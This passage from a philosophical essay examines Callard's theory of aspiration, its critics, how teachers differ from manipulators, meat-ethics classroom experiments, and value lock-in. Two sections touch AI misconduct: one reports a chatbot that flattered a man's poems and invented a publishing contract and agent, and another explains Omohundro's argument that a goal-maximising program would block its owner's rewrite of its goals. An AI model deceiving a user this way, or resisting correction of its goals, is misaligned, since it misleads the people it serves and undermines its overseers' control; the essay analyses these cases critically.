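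Paul could answer that people deserve sympathy whether or not their feelings are rational. Parents comfort a child who is afraid of thunder without thinking that the thunder will hurt her. So the need for respect does not show that the grief is rational. If it is rational, there may be a simpler explanation. Dougherty and colleagues argued that people can have good evidence about experiences they have never had. A woman who brought up three younger brothers and loved it has good grounds to think that she has lost something, and no proleptic reason is needed to explain those grounds. The case therefore counts more strongly against Paul's conclusion than in favour of a new kind of reason. Callard's account does better with a woman who has no clear evidence that motherhood would have suited her but who had been working towards it for years.

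Some couples who could not imagine a future without children eventually embrace the freedom of a life without them. Callard considers this the same kind of achievement as learning to love a child. She adds that others try to see things differently and find that they cannot.

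## Whether aspiration needs a new kind of reason: the critics since 2019

Most of Callard's critics agree that people work at acquiring new values, but doubt that philosophers need a new kind of reason to explain it. Katsafanas published his objections in a 2021 symposium on her book in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*. Her University of Chicago publication list (2025) includes a "Response to Critics" in the same symposium, but no paper answering Wolfson or Robert Hartman, who criticized her account of responsibility. A defender can build replies to all three from her book.

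### Learning to love running

Katsafanas used to detest running. He liked the clear head, the time outdoors and the challenge, but he wanted to stop at every moment of a run. He set out to make himself enjoy it, and in time he came to love running for its own sake. Katsafanas sees no need for proleptic reasons here, because he had enough reason to run at every point, though his reasons changed. He lost a reason against running as it became easier, and gained reasons for it as he began to enjoy things he hadn't noticed before, such as keeping going in spite of pain.

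Katsafanas is willing to grant Callard that a single desire cannot explain why a person tries to deepen it, but he says that people hardly ever act on just one. He also thinks it artificial to look for a single reason behind a pursuit that takes years. A medical student goes to classes, reads, talks to colleagues and gives injections. Explaining why she gives this injection to this patient requires much more than saying that she wants to become a doctor.

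A defender of Callard can ask why Katsafanas wanted to enjoy running. If he thought that enjoying it would get him outdoors more often, he was cultivating himself, as Callard was when she learned to eat meat in Hungary. If he suspected that running had something good in it that he was missing, he was more like the music student, and his list of reasons omits this suspicion. Katsafanas could add it to the list, but he would then have to show that acting on such a suspicion is as ordinary as acting on a wish for fresh air.

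### The worthy opponent

Callard says the student's interest in music and her interest in the grade combine into one reason, because merely adding them would describe a different person. Katsafanas replies that ordinary reasons often combine in this way. A skilled athlete wants to beat opponents who might beat him. Tying his shoes together would give him difficulty, and playing against children would give him wins, but neither would satisfy him. A masochist likewise wants both pain and pleasure, and would not be content with either alone.

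These examples show that reasons can fail to add up without being of a new kind. But the athlete understands both parts of what he wants, and he doesn't think his reason for playing is a poor one. The music student thinks hers is poor and hopes to replace it. If her reason is special, it must be because she knows it is inadequate.

Finally, Katsafanas objects that people rarely understand their goals completely. A man arguing with a friend knows that they are arguing about who is at fault, but he may not notice his own jealousy. Another man believes he is campaigning against immigration to defend his country's status, while onlookers attribute his campaign to economic anxiety and racism. Both men act intentionally. Katsafanas appeals to the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe, who thought that a person acts intentionally if she has even a rudimentary idea of what she is doing and why. The music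 student has such an idea, because she can say that music seems valuable to her, that she is trying to find out why, and that people she respects love it.

Unlike the two men, the student knows that she is missing something and is trying to find out what it is. Anscombe's test also shows only whether a person acts for a reason, not whether the reason is good. A man who spends his savings on building a perpetual motion machine passes it. So Katsafanas has shown that the student's behaviour makes sense, but not yet that it would be reasonable for her to keep it up for years. He could probably show this in familiar terms, by asking how far she can trust the people she respects and what she would have to give up.

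### Curiosity

Wolfson thinks Callard makes the student puzzling by taking away her interest in music. The student already has a partial grasp of music's value, but Callard divides this grasp into a reason the student has now, such as the grade, and a reason she will have only if she succeeds. Wolfson objects that this leaves no room for the student's grasp to develop gradually.

Wolfson describes two students who might take the class. One has read a critic who evidently heard more in a performance than she did, and she wants to hear it too. She can explain this to anyone who asks and has no reason to find her answer unsatisfying. When the homework bores her, she reminds herself why she enrolled. The other student takes almost no pleasure in music, believes that she ought to, and feels guilty. Wolfson thinks Callard's descriptions fit this second student better. Her motive is less flattering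 than the first student's, but it is just as ordinary, and she already has it.

One of Callard's examples seems to resist this treatment. Sue and Anne enjoy music equally, but Sue is satisfied with how much she likes it, while Anne aspires to appreciate it more. According to Callard, only Anne has a reason to take a music appreciation class, and that reason cannot come from her liking for music, since Sue likes it just as much. Wolfson answers that Anne is also dissatisfied. Whether her dissatisfaction comes from curiosity or wounded pride, it is part of her present motivation, so Bernard Williams could count it as the source of an internal reason.

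Curiosity also weakens Callard's argument about desires. Someone curious about a Bruckner symphony will be satisfied only when she understands it better. Her curiosity is an ordinary desire, and it explains why she tries to deepen her appreciation.

Wolfson thinks that Callard exaggerates the aspirant's ignorance in other cases too. Callard says that a student who takes chemistry to understand the "structure of matter" probably pictures little more than a labeled tinker-toy. Wolfson replies that chemists use ball-and-stick models themselves, so the student's idea is roughly right. He adds that a person ordering liver and onions for the first time doesn't know what she is getting either, and we don't need a special theory of reasons to explain her choice.

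Callard and Wolfson also disagree about what an aspirant pays attention to. Callard argues that a would-be doctor cannot simply aim at helping patients, because she does not yet know what medical help involves. She can aim only at learning what her goal amounts to. Wolfson compares her to a cook who wants to make a Provençal stew he ate in a restaurant. The cook has to learn the recipe, but his aim is still to make the stew. Wolfson also argues that Callard's reasoning rules out too much. If the would-be doctor's ignorance of medicine kept her from aiming at medicine, her ignorance of its value would keep her from aiming at that value.

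Callard accepts that aspirants are "more self-oriented than they should be". The music student has to devote some of her attention to checking whether she is attending to the music. Wolfson finds this unrealistic, and absurd when applied to love, because people newly in love don't have to fight boredom.

Some people do have to monitor their own attention, though. Suppose a man moves in with a woman who has a six-year-old son. He hopes to love the boy but finds his company rather dull, and his mind wanders while the boy describes a cartoon at length. He may ask himself whether he is really listening, and this need not mean that he cares more about himself than about the boy. Wolfson could say that the man will not love the boy until something about the boy appeals to him, and that for now he is mostly being kind to his partner. This seems true, but he is much more likely to find something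 appealing if he makes himself listen. Callard describes this stage well. Her account would be better if it also made room for the first time the boy makes him laugh, because after that he has a pleasure to return to as well as his resolution. Wolfson complains that she hardly engages with Aristotle, who gave such pleasures a central place. Callard has since published a chapter on Aristotle's theory of habituation, in 2022.

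The critics seem to be right that aspiration does not need a new kind of reason. Familiar reasons, such as curiosity, respect for other people's judgment and an awareness of one's own limits, can explain why a person begins and why she continues. Callard's other main idea, that the student's efforts are subject to a standard she has not yet mastered, does not depend on proleptic reasons, since a student who listens out of curiosity can also misjudge a slow movement and find this out later.

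### The would-be gangster

If later selves set the standard, it matters whether they have learned to appreciate something good. Callard argues in the chapter *Self-Creation and Responsibility* that aspiration is a kind of learning and that nobody can learn what is not there. If a gangster's life has no value, there is no value to grasp, so nobody can aspire to it. Rosen (2019) explains in a student newspaper piece, *Matt Rosen ’20 reviews a recent book through a philosophical lens*, that a young man can still have the ambition to be a gangster, or cultivate himself for the part.

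Callard uses "ambition" to mean the pursuit of a large goal whose value a person thinks she already understands. DemystifySci describes her contrast between a would-be gangster and a would-be writer. The gangster mostly wants the spoils of a life of crime, and he knows what these are. When a young writer hopes to get rich, established writers tell her there are better ways to do it, because they think writing has a value she can't see yet. Callard adds that great achievers have usually been both ambitious and aspirational, but people can have too much ambition and too little aspiration.

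The contrast works because this gangster's motive is money. Wolfson's recruit, who half understands the code of silence and wants to live by it, is harder to dismiss. Callard can say that the recruit will learn nothing, because the code has no value. But people can try to learn things that are not there to be learned. A prospector can sensibly search for gold in a hill that contains none if the rocks look promising. Callard writes in her chapter that people can believe they are aspiring only when they think there is something to aspire to, and the recruit does think so. On her view, he is wrong to think he is aspiring, and he could not discover this by examining his own motives.

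Callard has a good reason to be strict about what counts as aspiration. If any set of attitudes acquired through hard work counted as a success, a woman who takes a pill to make her love sorting buttons would be as good a judge of her new life as a music lover is of hers. But Callard could stay strict and still allow that a person may have been rational to pursue something that turns out to be worthless. Few gang recruits have that excuse, since they know what gangs do to people. A recruit might also learn something real about loyalty or courage from the other members, and Callard can allow that he is aspiring to loyalty, even though a gang is a terrible place to learn it.

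The philosopher Kate Manne complains that aspiration is often a matter of "securing an upgrade in relation to bankrupt moral values", such as a thinner body or a fancier degree. She also objects that Callard's examples are middle-class. *Enough Is Enough*, a reply in The Point that quotes her complaint, answers that everyone already knows people want to be thinner and richer, that Callard is asking about something else, and that working-class children may also want to discover art or become doctors.

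In Callard's terms, someone who wants a fancier degree for the status is ambitious, so she is no counterexample to the theory. Manne's complaint is more troubling for a person trying to understand her own motives. Wolfson suspects that vanity moves some of Callard's aspirants, which would explain why they choose pursuits that society admires. He also mentions that a student who goes into medicine to help people may end up caring more about her income. She might believe throughout that she was learning what medicine is worth.

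### Credit and blame for what one becomes

Callard treats praise and blame differently because nobody can aspire to be bad. A person deserves praise for a feature of herself to the extent that aspiration helps explain why she has it, and blame to the extent that she culpably failed to aspire to a better one.

Suppose one man trains himself for three years to be ruthless and another drifts into ruthlessness by keeping bad company. Callard's view implies that both are to blame only for what they failed to do, which is odd because the first man seems to deserve blame for what he did as well. She could reply that his discipline shows how capable he was of becoming someone better, which makes his failure more culpable. That may give the right verdict about him, but it still doesn't blame him for the training itself.

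In his review, Hartman raises three problems with the theory. The first starts from the plausible idea that people are responsible for what they become only because they are responsible for the actions that made them that way. A person is usually responsible for the result of an action only if she foresaw or could reasonably have foreseen it. But if aspirants are as ignorant as Callard says, they cannot foresee what they will become, so they seem to deserve no credit for it.

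Callard could answer that people can be responsible for a result they foresaw only in outline. A drunk driver is responsible for the lamp post he hits, even though he could not have predicted which one it would be. The music student cannot foresee what she will hear in Bruckner, but she can foresee that she may come to love music. This is a good answer, but it requires Callard to admit that aspirants know a fair amount about what they are aspiring to, and Wolfson says she underrates that knowledge.

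Hartman's second problem is that the theory holds people responsible for too much. Callard writes that aspiration begins before the aspirant has any control over her relation to the value, for example when her parents take her to concerts. If aspiration is enough for responsibility, a small child earns a little credit for being taken to a concert. Callard could fix this by keeping to her definition of aspiration as a process in which people *work* to care about something new. The concerts would then prepare the child for aspiration without being part of it. Callard also says that parents and teachers assist an aspirant's activity rather than replace it, which presupposes that the aspirant is already doing something.

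The third problem is that the theory assigns people too little responsibility for their own characters. Suppose a woman already values patience, makes a plan to become more patient, and succeeds. Such self-cultivation seems a clear example of being responsible for one's own character, yet on Callard's theory people get credit only for aspiration. The banker who left Wall Street for clown school would get no credit either.

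Callard might say that the woman once had to aspire to value patience, so aspiration still helps explain the result. This would cover some people, but others absorbed the value as children and never worked at acquiring it. It would be better to limit the theory to responsibility for one's values. The theory would then explain only how people earn credit for caring about new things, and the woman could get credit for her patience as people do for carrying out any other difficult plan. This fits Callard's description of the self-cultivator as becoming "a more coherent version of the person she was before". Hartman's objection does seem to refute the theory as stated, since Callard applies it to features of the self in general.

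### Signs that an aspiration is failing

Wolfson says Callard recognizes the danger of reaching the end of a long pursuit and finding nothing there. He suggests, unkindly, that this happened to her with the theory of aspiration. He has himself taken up things because he thought he ought to appreciate them, and at least sometimes he suddenly realized that he didn't care about them at all.

His first student could notice this sooner if, when her enthusiasm fades, she goes back to whatever drew her in and checks whether it still does. Using chocolate to get through a dull evening becomes a bad sign if she can no longer remember anything about the music that made her want to stay. She might also ask whether she would continue if nobody ever found out that she had learned to love Bruckner. If not, she is probably after admiration.

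White (2023), in *Backsliding and Bad Faith*, distinguishes how people think of themselves from how the world appears to them. A woman may think of herself as a parent, and chances to act as a parent may also stand out to her. The two usually go together, but they differ in an aspirant, who has committed herself to changing before the world looks different to her, and in people who are deceiving themselves. An aspirant and a self-deceiver may therefore look the same at any one time. Over a longer period, the way the world appears to the aspirant should come closer to matching how she thinks of herself. If a man has called himself a music lover for three years and still notices mainly how long the concert is, he has reason to doubt the description.

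An aspirant can also have too little contact with a thing to count as pursuing it. Wolfson imagines someone tired of city life who dreams of starting a farm but has romantic ideas about farming and no experience of it. He doubts that she wants to run a farm, even if she is taking steps towards it. She could find out whether she does by working on one for a few weeks in bad weather.

A person can use these checks to find out whether she is coming to value something, but not whether it deserves to be valued. An astrologer absorbed in her charts would pass most of them. To judge the value of a pursuit, a person needs evidence from outside it. Katsafanas observes that all of Callard's aspirants have models, people who already love music or practise medicine. Someone trying to appreciate a thing that nobody else values has no models, so she has to rely much more on whether the pursuit helps or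 harms other things she cares about.

In a passage that Wolfson quotes, Callard explains why advice to give up is out of place at first. The early stages of aspiration resemble a wish or a hope, and may be too tenuous for anyone to criticize as irrational. A simple calculation shows how grounds for giving up can accumulate. Suppose the music student starts with a 0.4 chance of coming to love music. Suppose also that in any month, students who will come to love it have an even chance of noticing something new in what they hear, whatever happened in other months, and that the rest never do. If a month passes and she has noticed nothing, her chance falls to

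$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.5}{0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6} = 0.25$$

Her chance falls to about 0.14 after a second such month and about 0.08 after a third. Boredom alone does not lower it, because future music lovers are bored too. Advice to give up would be premature in the first month, but a candid friend might fairly offer it by the end of the third. If she has noticed even one new thing by then, her chance is much higher.

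She would be aspiring irrationally if she refused to take such evidence into account, crammed for the exam in a way that taught her to hate the music, or gave up her degree for music after one pleasant afternoon. Wolfson remarks that a new form of rationality ought to bring new forms of irrationality, but these are the familiar mistakes of ignoring unwelcome evidence, choosing poor means and staking too much on a hunch.

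If Wolfson's student does stop, she may decide that she gave music a good try and isn't very interested, while still believing in an abstract way that it is valuable. She would then have the first of Scheffler's four components but would have stopped working on the other three.

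## How teachers help, and how they can mislead

A student who wonders whether to give up on music will probably ask her teacher. He knows music far better than she does, so his advice is worth having, but for the same reason she can't easily check it. If he tells her to keep going, she has to decide how far to trust him about something she hopes to judge for herself.

### Three models of education

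In her 2017 paper on liberal education, Callard asks what undergraduates are doing when they study subjects they do not yet care about. On what she calls the parental model, a student doesn't need to know what is good about her education, because the adults in charge know it for her. Callard quotes the philosopher Harry Brighouse, who argues that accepting parental obligation already means accepting that adults know better than children what should happen to those children. Callard thinks the parental model is right for small children, but teenagers start to rebel against it, and she finds it disrespectful to college students. A professor may know more than her students about what makes lives go well in general, but that gives her no authority to work out the meaning of their lives for them.

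A good shopper knows what she needs before she enters the shop. A student taking her first course in art history can't shop like this, because the course is meant to teach her what there is to want from art. The consumer model of education therefore doesn't fit her, since on that model a student already knows what she wants and pays the college to provide it. It is still reasonable for students to want their money's worth, since they do shop for classes and review them afterwards, and many go deep into debt.

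In Callard's own model, the student is an aspirant. Learning what is good for her is her own work, though she can't do it alone. She looks for mentors and cares a great deal about their opinion of her progress, but she is trying to stop needing it.

The other two models fit some students. A nurse who takes statistics because a promotion requires it is a consumer in Callard's sense, and there is nothing wrong with that. A college that makes everyone take a science course acts a little like a parent. Callard claims only that people understand her ideal and that neither of the other models can describe it. She does not claim to know how many students live up to it, and she grants that the freedom to pursue it often depends on privilege.

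Many new students don't know which subject they will come to love. Callard began college in physics and switched to classics. She considers an objection, drawn from the philosopher David Velleman, that "becoming someone" is not yet a definite aim, just as "winning" doesn't specify a game. She replies that the description is incomplete because the student is still working out her aim. A suit that a tailor hasn't yet cut to anyone's figure has no size, but that doesn't mean it fits everyone. Colleges make this search possible by offering many subjects and time to explore them. Their professors will help a student make progress in philosophy if she devotes herself to it, but they leave that choice to her.

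Callard also doubts that curiosity can drive such a search, because people are curious only about things they have some idea of. This is not a very strong objection to Wolfson's view that curiosity is enough to explain why students begin. A new student cannot be curious about a physics problem she has never heard of, but she can be once a teacher presents it to her, and her curiosity may then lead her to the next one.

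### "Another sentence"

The best teacher Callard ever had stared at her intently while she spoke, and often replied, "Another sentence." Callard always panicked at first, because she thought she had said everything she had to say. Then, to her surprise, she would find another sentence. Years later she asked why the teacher no longer taught the course. The teacher said she stopped teaching a book once she knew it too well to be curious about what other people would say about it.

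This teacher showed Callard that there was more to say and left her to say it. The parental model doesn't fit, because the teacher didn't tell Callard what to think. Nor does the consumer model, because she wasn't satisfying a wish that Callard had brought to the class. But a student who has misunderstood the book may respond to this method with just another confused sentence, so she needs other kinds of help too.

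Teachers help partly by letting students watch someone who already cares. When a music teacher stops a recording of a symphony because he wants to hear four bars again, his students see that someone can care about four bars. They can't yet tell whether he is right to, but they learn more about what loving music involves than they would from a list of the symphony's merits.

A beginner who is told to listen carefully may not know what to do. If her teacher asks her to raise her hand when the opening tune comes back, she has a task she can fail at. Suppose she misses the tune because the cellos now play it, lower and slower. The teacher plays the passage again and tells her to follow the cellos, and she hears it. She relied on him to know where to listen, but she heard the tune for herself. Murdoch's M had to redirect her attention without such help.

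The teacher also corrects the student's judgements. When she writes that the slow movement is sad, he asks which part is sad and whether it would still be sad at twice the speed. She may decide that she only meant it was slow. MacIntyre is right that a beginner has to accept some standards before she can judge them, but a good correction also gives her something to listen for. If the teacher only tells her that she is wrong, she may learn to repeat his opinions without hearing any more in the music than before.

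A music teacher can keep a student going through the dull weeks by setting deadlines, encouraging her, and telling her that most of his students were bored in November too. If things go well, by spring she tells him that a recording he admires is too slow, and she can say where it drags. He may disagree, but he should be pleased that she is now relying on her own ear. Some teachers find this hard because they like being needed, and they may go on correcting a student long after she could have corrected herself.

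### What a student can take on trust

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can take another person's word that something is beautiful. *Aesthetic Testimony*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the name "pessimism" to the view that people cannot legitimately form aesthetic judgements in this way. A pessimist accepts that someone who hasn't seen a film can learn from a friend how long it is, but denies that they can properly conclude from the friend's report that it is beautiful.

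Fileva (2023), in *My Delicate Taste*, explains Robert Hopkins's distinction between two kinds of pessimism about aesthetic testimony. According to "unavailability" pessimism, testimony cannot give people aesthetic knowledge at all. According to "unusability" pessimism, it may be able to, but relying on testimony breaks some further rule about how people should form their opinions of beauty. Fileva argues that none of the arguments for pessimism defeats a plausible version of optimism, though she thinks optimists still have to explain why pessimism is so appealing.

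The music student doesn't need to settle this dispute before she enrols. People often choose films on their friends' advice, and pessimists usually treat such recommendations as a special case, because a recommendation guides what a person does and isn't a considered judgement of the film. The student can likewise take her teacher's word that the slow movement is worth another hour of her time.

Some pessimists argue that believing on testimony that something is good gives nobody a rational basis for admiring it. It would be odd for the student to say that she admires Bruckner because her teacher told her he was good. Of Scheffler's four components of valuing, her teacher can give her the belief that the music is good and some reason to listen to it. She has to develop the emotional sensitivity herself before she can judge whether her feelings are warranted.

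Moral testimony raises a similar problem. A woman who stops eating meat only because a friend says that eating it is wrong may be doing the right thing, but she can't explain it to her brother or work out whether the same reason applies to eggs and leather. However, waiting to understand can do much more harm in morality than in music. Nobody suffers if the student puts off admiring Bruckner until she hears what is good about him. But if a sensible friend warns her that a joke will humiliate a colleague, she should not tell the joke, and she can work out why later. People therefore often have good reason to follow moral advice before they fully understand it, and an unscrupulous teacher can exploit this.

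### Choosing whom to trust

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how laypeople should evaluate what experts tell them and decide which of two or more rivals to believe. He suggests that they look at

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals',
- whether other experts agree with them,
- what people qualified to assess them think, including any credentials they hold,
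- their interests and biases, and
- their track records.

A track record is most useful when a layperson can check it. People who know no astronomy can still see whether an eclipse happens on the day an astronomer predicted.

The music student can check some of these things. If two teachers disagree about how a beginner should start, she can find out where they trained and whether either earns more by keeping students longer. But she has no test like an eclipse. The closest thing is a record of former students who came to love music, and they judge music's worth by values they acquired in the class. She could ask whether those students can pick out a melody that she misses, or whether they still go to concerts after the class ends. If so, the teacher has taught them something, though this doesn't show that it was worth learning.

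Critics of Goldman's approach say a novice would need expertise to use such evidence well. For example, the student may not be able to tell which teacher has answered the other's objections and which has only sounded more confident. The evidence probably helps her avoid frauds more than it helps her choose between two respectable teachers.

An honest teacher can also be wrong. *My Delicate Taste* opens with Cordelia, a character in Rebecca West's novel *The Fountain Overflows* who wants to become a violinist. She works hard and has some success, but she has no real musical talent. In the novel, her teacher sincerely believes she is gifted and urges her on. Cordelia can't hear what is wrong with her playing, and the applause seems to confirm her teacher's opinion, so she has little reason to doubt it and spends her youth pursuing a career she can't have.

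### Telling a teacher from a manipulator

A manipulator may set tasks, direct attention and encourage people just as a teacher does, but his methods would work even if there were nothing good to find. The pill that makes Aneri love sorting buttons works this way. The music teacher who tells his student to follow the cellos can succeed only if the tune is there. He could keep her in her seat with chocolate even if the music were worthless, but the chocolate wouldn't make her hear a tune.

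A beginner often can't apply this distinction directly, because she doesn't yet know what there is to find, so she has to rely on outward signs. Two useful ones are whether the teacher ever changes his mind and whether he sends students to people who disagree with him. Whether he welcomes questions is less informative. A person who treats every doubt as disloyalty probably has something to hide, but a good violin teacher may tell a child to hold the bow a certain way for a month and explain why later, and a manipulator may enjoy questions because he is better at arguing than his students are.

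The student can also talk to former students, as long as they no longer depend on the teacher and haven't just adopted one another's opinions. Suppose she thinks a teacher is equally likely to be good or manipulative. Suppose also that 80% of a good teacher's former students would praise him, and 40% of a manipulator's. If she asks one and hears praise, the odds that he is good rise to 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%. If three praise him independently, the odds are

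$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.4}\right)^3 = 8 \text{ to } 1$$

which is a probability of about 89%. If the second and third are only repeating what the first said, it stays at 67%.

Goldman draws a similar conclusion about a guru's followers. If they would believe whatever he said, their agreement is no further evidence that he is right, however many of them there are. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, calls this the non-independence principle and argues that it is not true in general. One reason to doubt it is that followers may have used good judgement in choosing whom to follow. If three experienced musicians all defer to the same teacher, the student has some evidence that he is worth trusting, even if they now repeat his views.

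Former students are less help if the manipulator is skilled. If 80% of his students would praise him, the same share as for a good teacher, each favorable report multiplies the odds by 1, and even a hundred independent reports would not change them. She can partly get around this by asking about things she already cares about, such as whether the students lost money or old friends. She should also look for people who left, though their reports can mislead her as well. Some people leave good teachers because they dislike what they hear about themselves, and Alcibiades avoided Socrates for this reason even though he admired him.

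The third sign is freedom to leave. A group that takes its members' savings and cuts them off from their families makes it hard for them to act on their doubts. But leaving a surgical training programme is also expensive, and that doesn't mean surgeons are manipulating their trainees. A teacher can also show all these signs and be wrong. An astrology teacher who treats her students well and believes what she teaches may answer every question, introduce her former students and refund anyone who wants to stop, even though the planets don't shape anyone's character.

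### The meat-ethics experiments

It is also hard to tell whether teaching changes what students value or only what they say in class. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) tested this by looking at students' food purchases. Cokelet and Singer expected students who studied the ethics of eating meat to buy less of it. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference, because his earlier research found that philosophy professors were more likely than other professors to call eating meat wrong but reported eating about as much of it.

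In 2017, researchers divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels arguing that the pleasure of eating meat does not justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. These students then discussed the article for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant and could watch an optional 11-minute film containing factory-farm footage. The control group did similar work on charitable giving. About a week later, 43% of the meat-ethics group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the control group.

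The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 of the students. They focused mainly on purchases of at least $4.99, which were more likely to be meals. The share of these containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat-ethics group and stayed at 52% in the control group. Many students apparently bought meat a little less often, but hardly anyone seems to have become a vegetarian.

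The researchers also gave students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant. Only 10% of those who used them chose a vegetarian or vegan item, whichever topic they had studied. But only a third of the vouchers were used, so the researchers could easily have missed a small effect. The lesson on charity may even have backfired, since students who had read Singer's argument against spending money on luxuries were less likely than the others to say they planned to avoid such spending.

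All the teaching assistants who taught meat ethics in 2017 were vegetarians, so students might have been copying them, and the film might have mattered more than the argument. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, addressed both possibilities in a second experiment in 2019. All 730 students in the analysis studied meat ethics, about half of them saw the film, and most of the teaching assistants ate meat. The researchers had receipts for only 113 of these students and compared them with 226 students from outside the classes.

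| Purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, meat ethics | 52% | 45% |
| 2017, charity | 52% | 52% |
| 2019, meat ethics with film | 51% | 37% |
| 2019, meat ethics without film | 50% | 47% |
| 2019, comparison group | 52% | 53% |

The small fall among students who did not see the film could easily be due to chance. When the researchers counted purchases of every size, that group's share fell from 30% to 25%, which was barely statistically significant. The film made no detectable difference to students' opinions. In both groups combined, the share who called eating factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37% to 54%. Purchases fell by about as much among students whose teaching assistants ate meat as among those whose teaching assistants did not, which is evidence against students simply copying their teachers.

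Before the class ended, students could also pledge anonymously to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, and 39% did. They may have influenced one another. One teaching assistant said a student stood up and announced plans to pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

Scientific American reported that the lesson in the first experiment may have had lasting effects. The researchers themselves estimated that the effect lasted at least several weeks, but the pandemic prevented them from following the 2019 students for longer. They also describe an experiment by Jalil and colleagues with 215 students in ten economics classes at Occidental College. Half of the classes learned how meat affects the climate and health, and the other half, the control group, learned about economic inequality. Among the students taught about meat, it fell from about 58% to 54% of purchases, then slowly returned to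 roughly its old level by the end of the year. The control group's share stayed about the same. In a longer trial of similar climate information, covering more than 100,000 meals, the students who received the information cut their meat consumption by 5.6 percentage points and showed no sign of going back over three years.

Most attempts to get people to eat fewer animal products have very little effect. In *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem*, Green, Smith and Mathur (2025) combined results from 112 interventions involving about 87,000 people and found an average effect of 0.07 standard deviations. The Riverside results may therefore be partly due to the students, who were young Californians already used to hearing about vegetarianism.

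The two Riverside experiments are good evidence that a short lesson can change what some students do, but weaker evidence that it changed their values. After the lesson, more students believed that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, and as a group they bought less meat. But in people who value something, such beliefs and behaviour go together, and here they were only loosely connected. In the first experiment, the correlation between calling factory-farmed meat unethical and the share of a student's purchases that contained meat was −0.13, so differences in that belief accounted for less than 2% of the variation in buying. More students also said after the lesson that they ought to feel guilty about eating such meat, but the researchers did not measure whether anyone felt guilty.

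Even a student who changed completely might not have acquired a new value. Rachels's argument appeals to readers who already think animal suffering matters. If such a student gives up meat because she notices what that belief implies, she is cultivating herself, as Callard did when she gave up vegetarianism to be a better guest. To find aspirants, researchers would need to follow people who began with little concern for animals and see whether they gradually came to feel more of it, act on it and stand by it.

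### Advice from machines

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, worries about people who take half-formed aims to an AI system. Someone drawn to a new kind of life often starts with attraction, anxiety and imitation, and needs time to experiment and be disappointed. An AI adviser can turn these early feelings into a ranked list of options or a plan within seconds. The plan may look like the person's own choice before she has found out what she wants, especially if the system treats her first stated preferences as settled. Ji calls this the "illusion of opting", using Ullmann-Margalit's term "opting" for making a big decision in full awareness of what it involves. Ji thinks people with few other advisers and little money to recover from a mistake are most at risk. Ji wants AI systems to state what they cannot predict, take account of users' circumstances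 and keep other options visible. Ji also wants institutions to help people return to paths that bad advice led them to abandon.

The argument is plausible, but the preprint contains no new data. It relies on other people's research and two examples. In the first, a security guard in Guangdong spent months showing his poems to a chatbot. It praised them, told him it had negotiated a 100,000-yuan publishing contract, and sent him to meet an agent who did not exist. In the second, a student chooses computer science because AI has made the degree look valuable, and AI then changes the entry-level jobs she hoped for.

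Neither example shows an adviser turning a vague aim into a plan too early. The guard's main problem was that the chatbot gave him false information, and the student could have made the same mistake by reading the newspaper. A better test would give some undecided students an AI adviser and others a human one, then compare how many subjects they tried before committing and how often they later changed course. Human careers advisers can also hurry people into plans, so the comparison might not favour them. Developers could also design an AI system to ask for another sentence before offering a plan.

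The guard's case shows that some of the tests for a good teacher would have done little to help him. He could ask the chatbot as many questions as he liked, and could have closed the conversation at any time. He needed someone outside the conversation, such as an editor or another poet, who could have told him what his poems were like and how publishers work. Instead, he got the evidence when the meeting he had carefully prepared for never took place. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation.

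## Value lock-in in persons and societies

People who are wrong about what is worth caring about seldom get evidence as clear as that which showed the guard he was wrong to trust the chatbot, and some arrange their lives so that they won't encounter it. Value lock-in is a state in which the present values of a person or a society become very hard to revise. It would end the learning that aspirants do, and it can happen whether or not anyone intends it.

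### Why a maximiser keeps its standard

Suppose a trading program always picks the option it predicts will put the most money in an account, and is on course to make $1 million next year. Its owner plans to rewrite it to buy beautiful stamps, after which the account would grow by only $400,000. Measured in money, the rewrite is a loss of $600,000, so if the program can block it for less than that, blocking it scores highest. Stamps may be better to have than money, but that doesn't affect the program's choice, because its standard counts a stamp only at its price.

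The same reasoning applies to any agent with a fixed standard *u* that could exchange it for another standard, *v*. Let *a*ᵤ be the best available act by *u* and *a*ᵥ the best by *v*. Then

$$u(a_u) \geq u(a_v)$$

because no act scores higher by *u* than *a*ᵤ. If the agent keeps *u*, it will do *a*ᵤ, and if it switches, it will do *a*ᵥ. By its present standard it cannot gain from the switch, and it will usually lose. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued along these lines in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems would tend to protect their goals. The argument assumes that the agent has the same options either way. If a stamp dealer offers the program $700,000 to accept the rewrite, it should accept.

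Parfit's young Russian comes close to being such an agent, since he foresaw that his ideals might fade and bound his later self to them. Most people differ from him in some way. They may not foresee that their values will change, if the end of history illusion is real, and few could prevent it. More importantly, they usually think their values could be mistaken. On Scheffler's account, a person who values something takes her attitudes to be warranted, and she may discover that they are not. If she also cares about caring for the right things, her present values give her a reason to stay open to correction. The argument therefore applies to people only to the extent that they treat their present values as beyond correction and can protect them.

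### When a score takes over

People can also become locked into a value without protecting anything. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the title term for what happens when people with rich or still developing values enter a setting that offers a simple, usually numerical, version of those values, and adopt that version. Someone buys a step counter to get healthier and ends up caring about her step count. Scholars who wanted to understand something come to pursue citations.

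Suppose the music student installs an app that gives her a point for every symphony she hears for the first time. At first the points get her to listen, as the chocolate did. But after a while she chooses short symphonies and plays them while she cooks. If she listened to one slow movement twelve times, she might hear the harmony shift, but she would earn at most one point. Her score is 140 and rising, so she doesn't sense that anything is wrong. By contrast, the child in MacIntyre's chess example starts out playing for candy and comes to play for the goods of the game.

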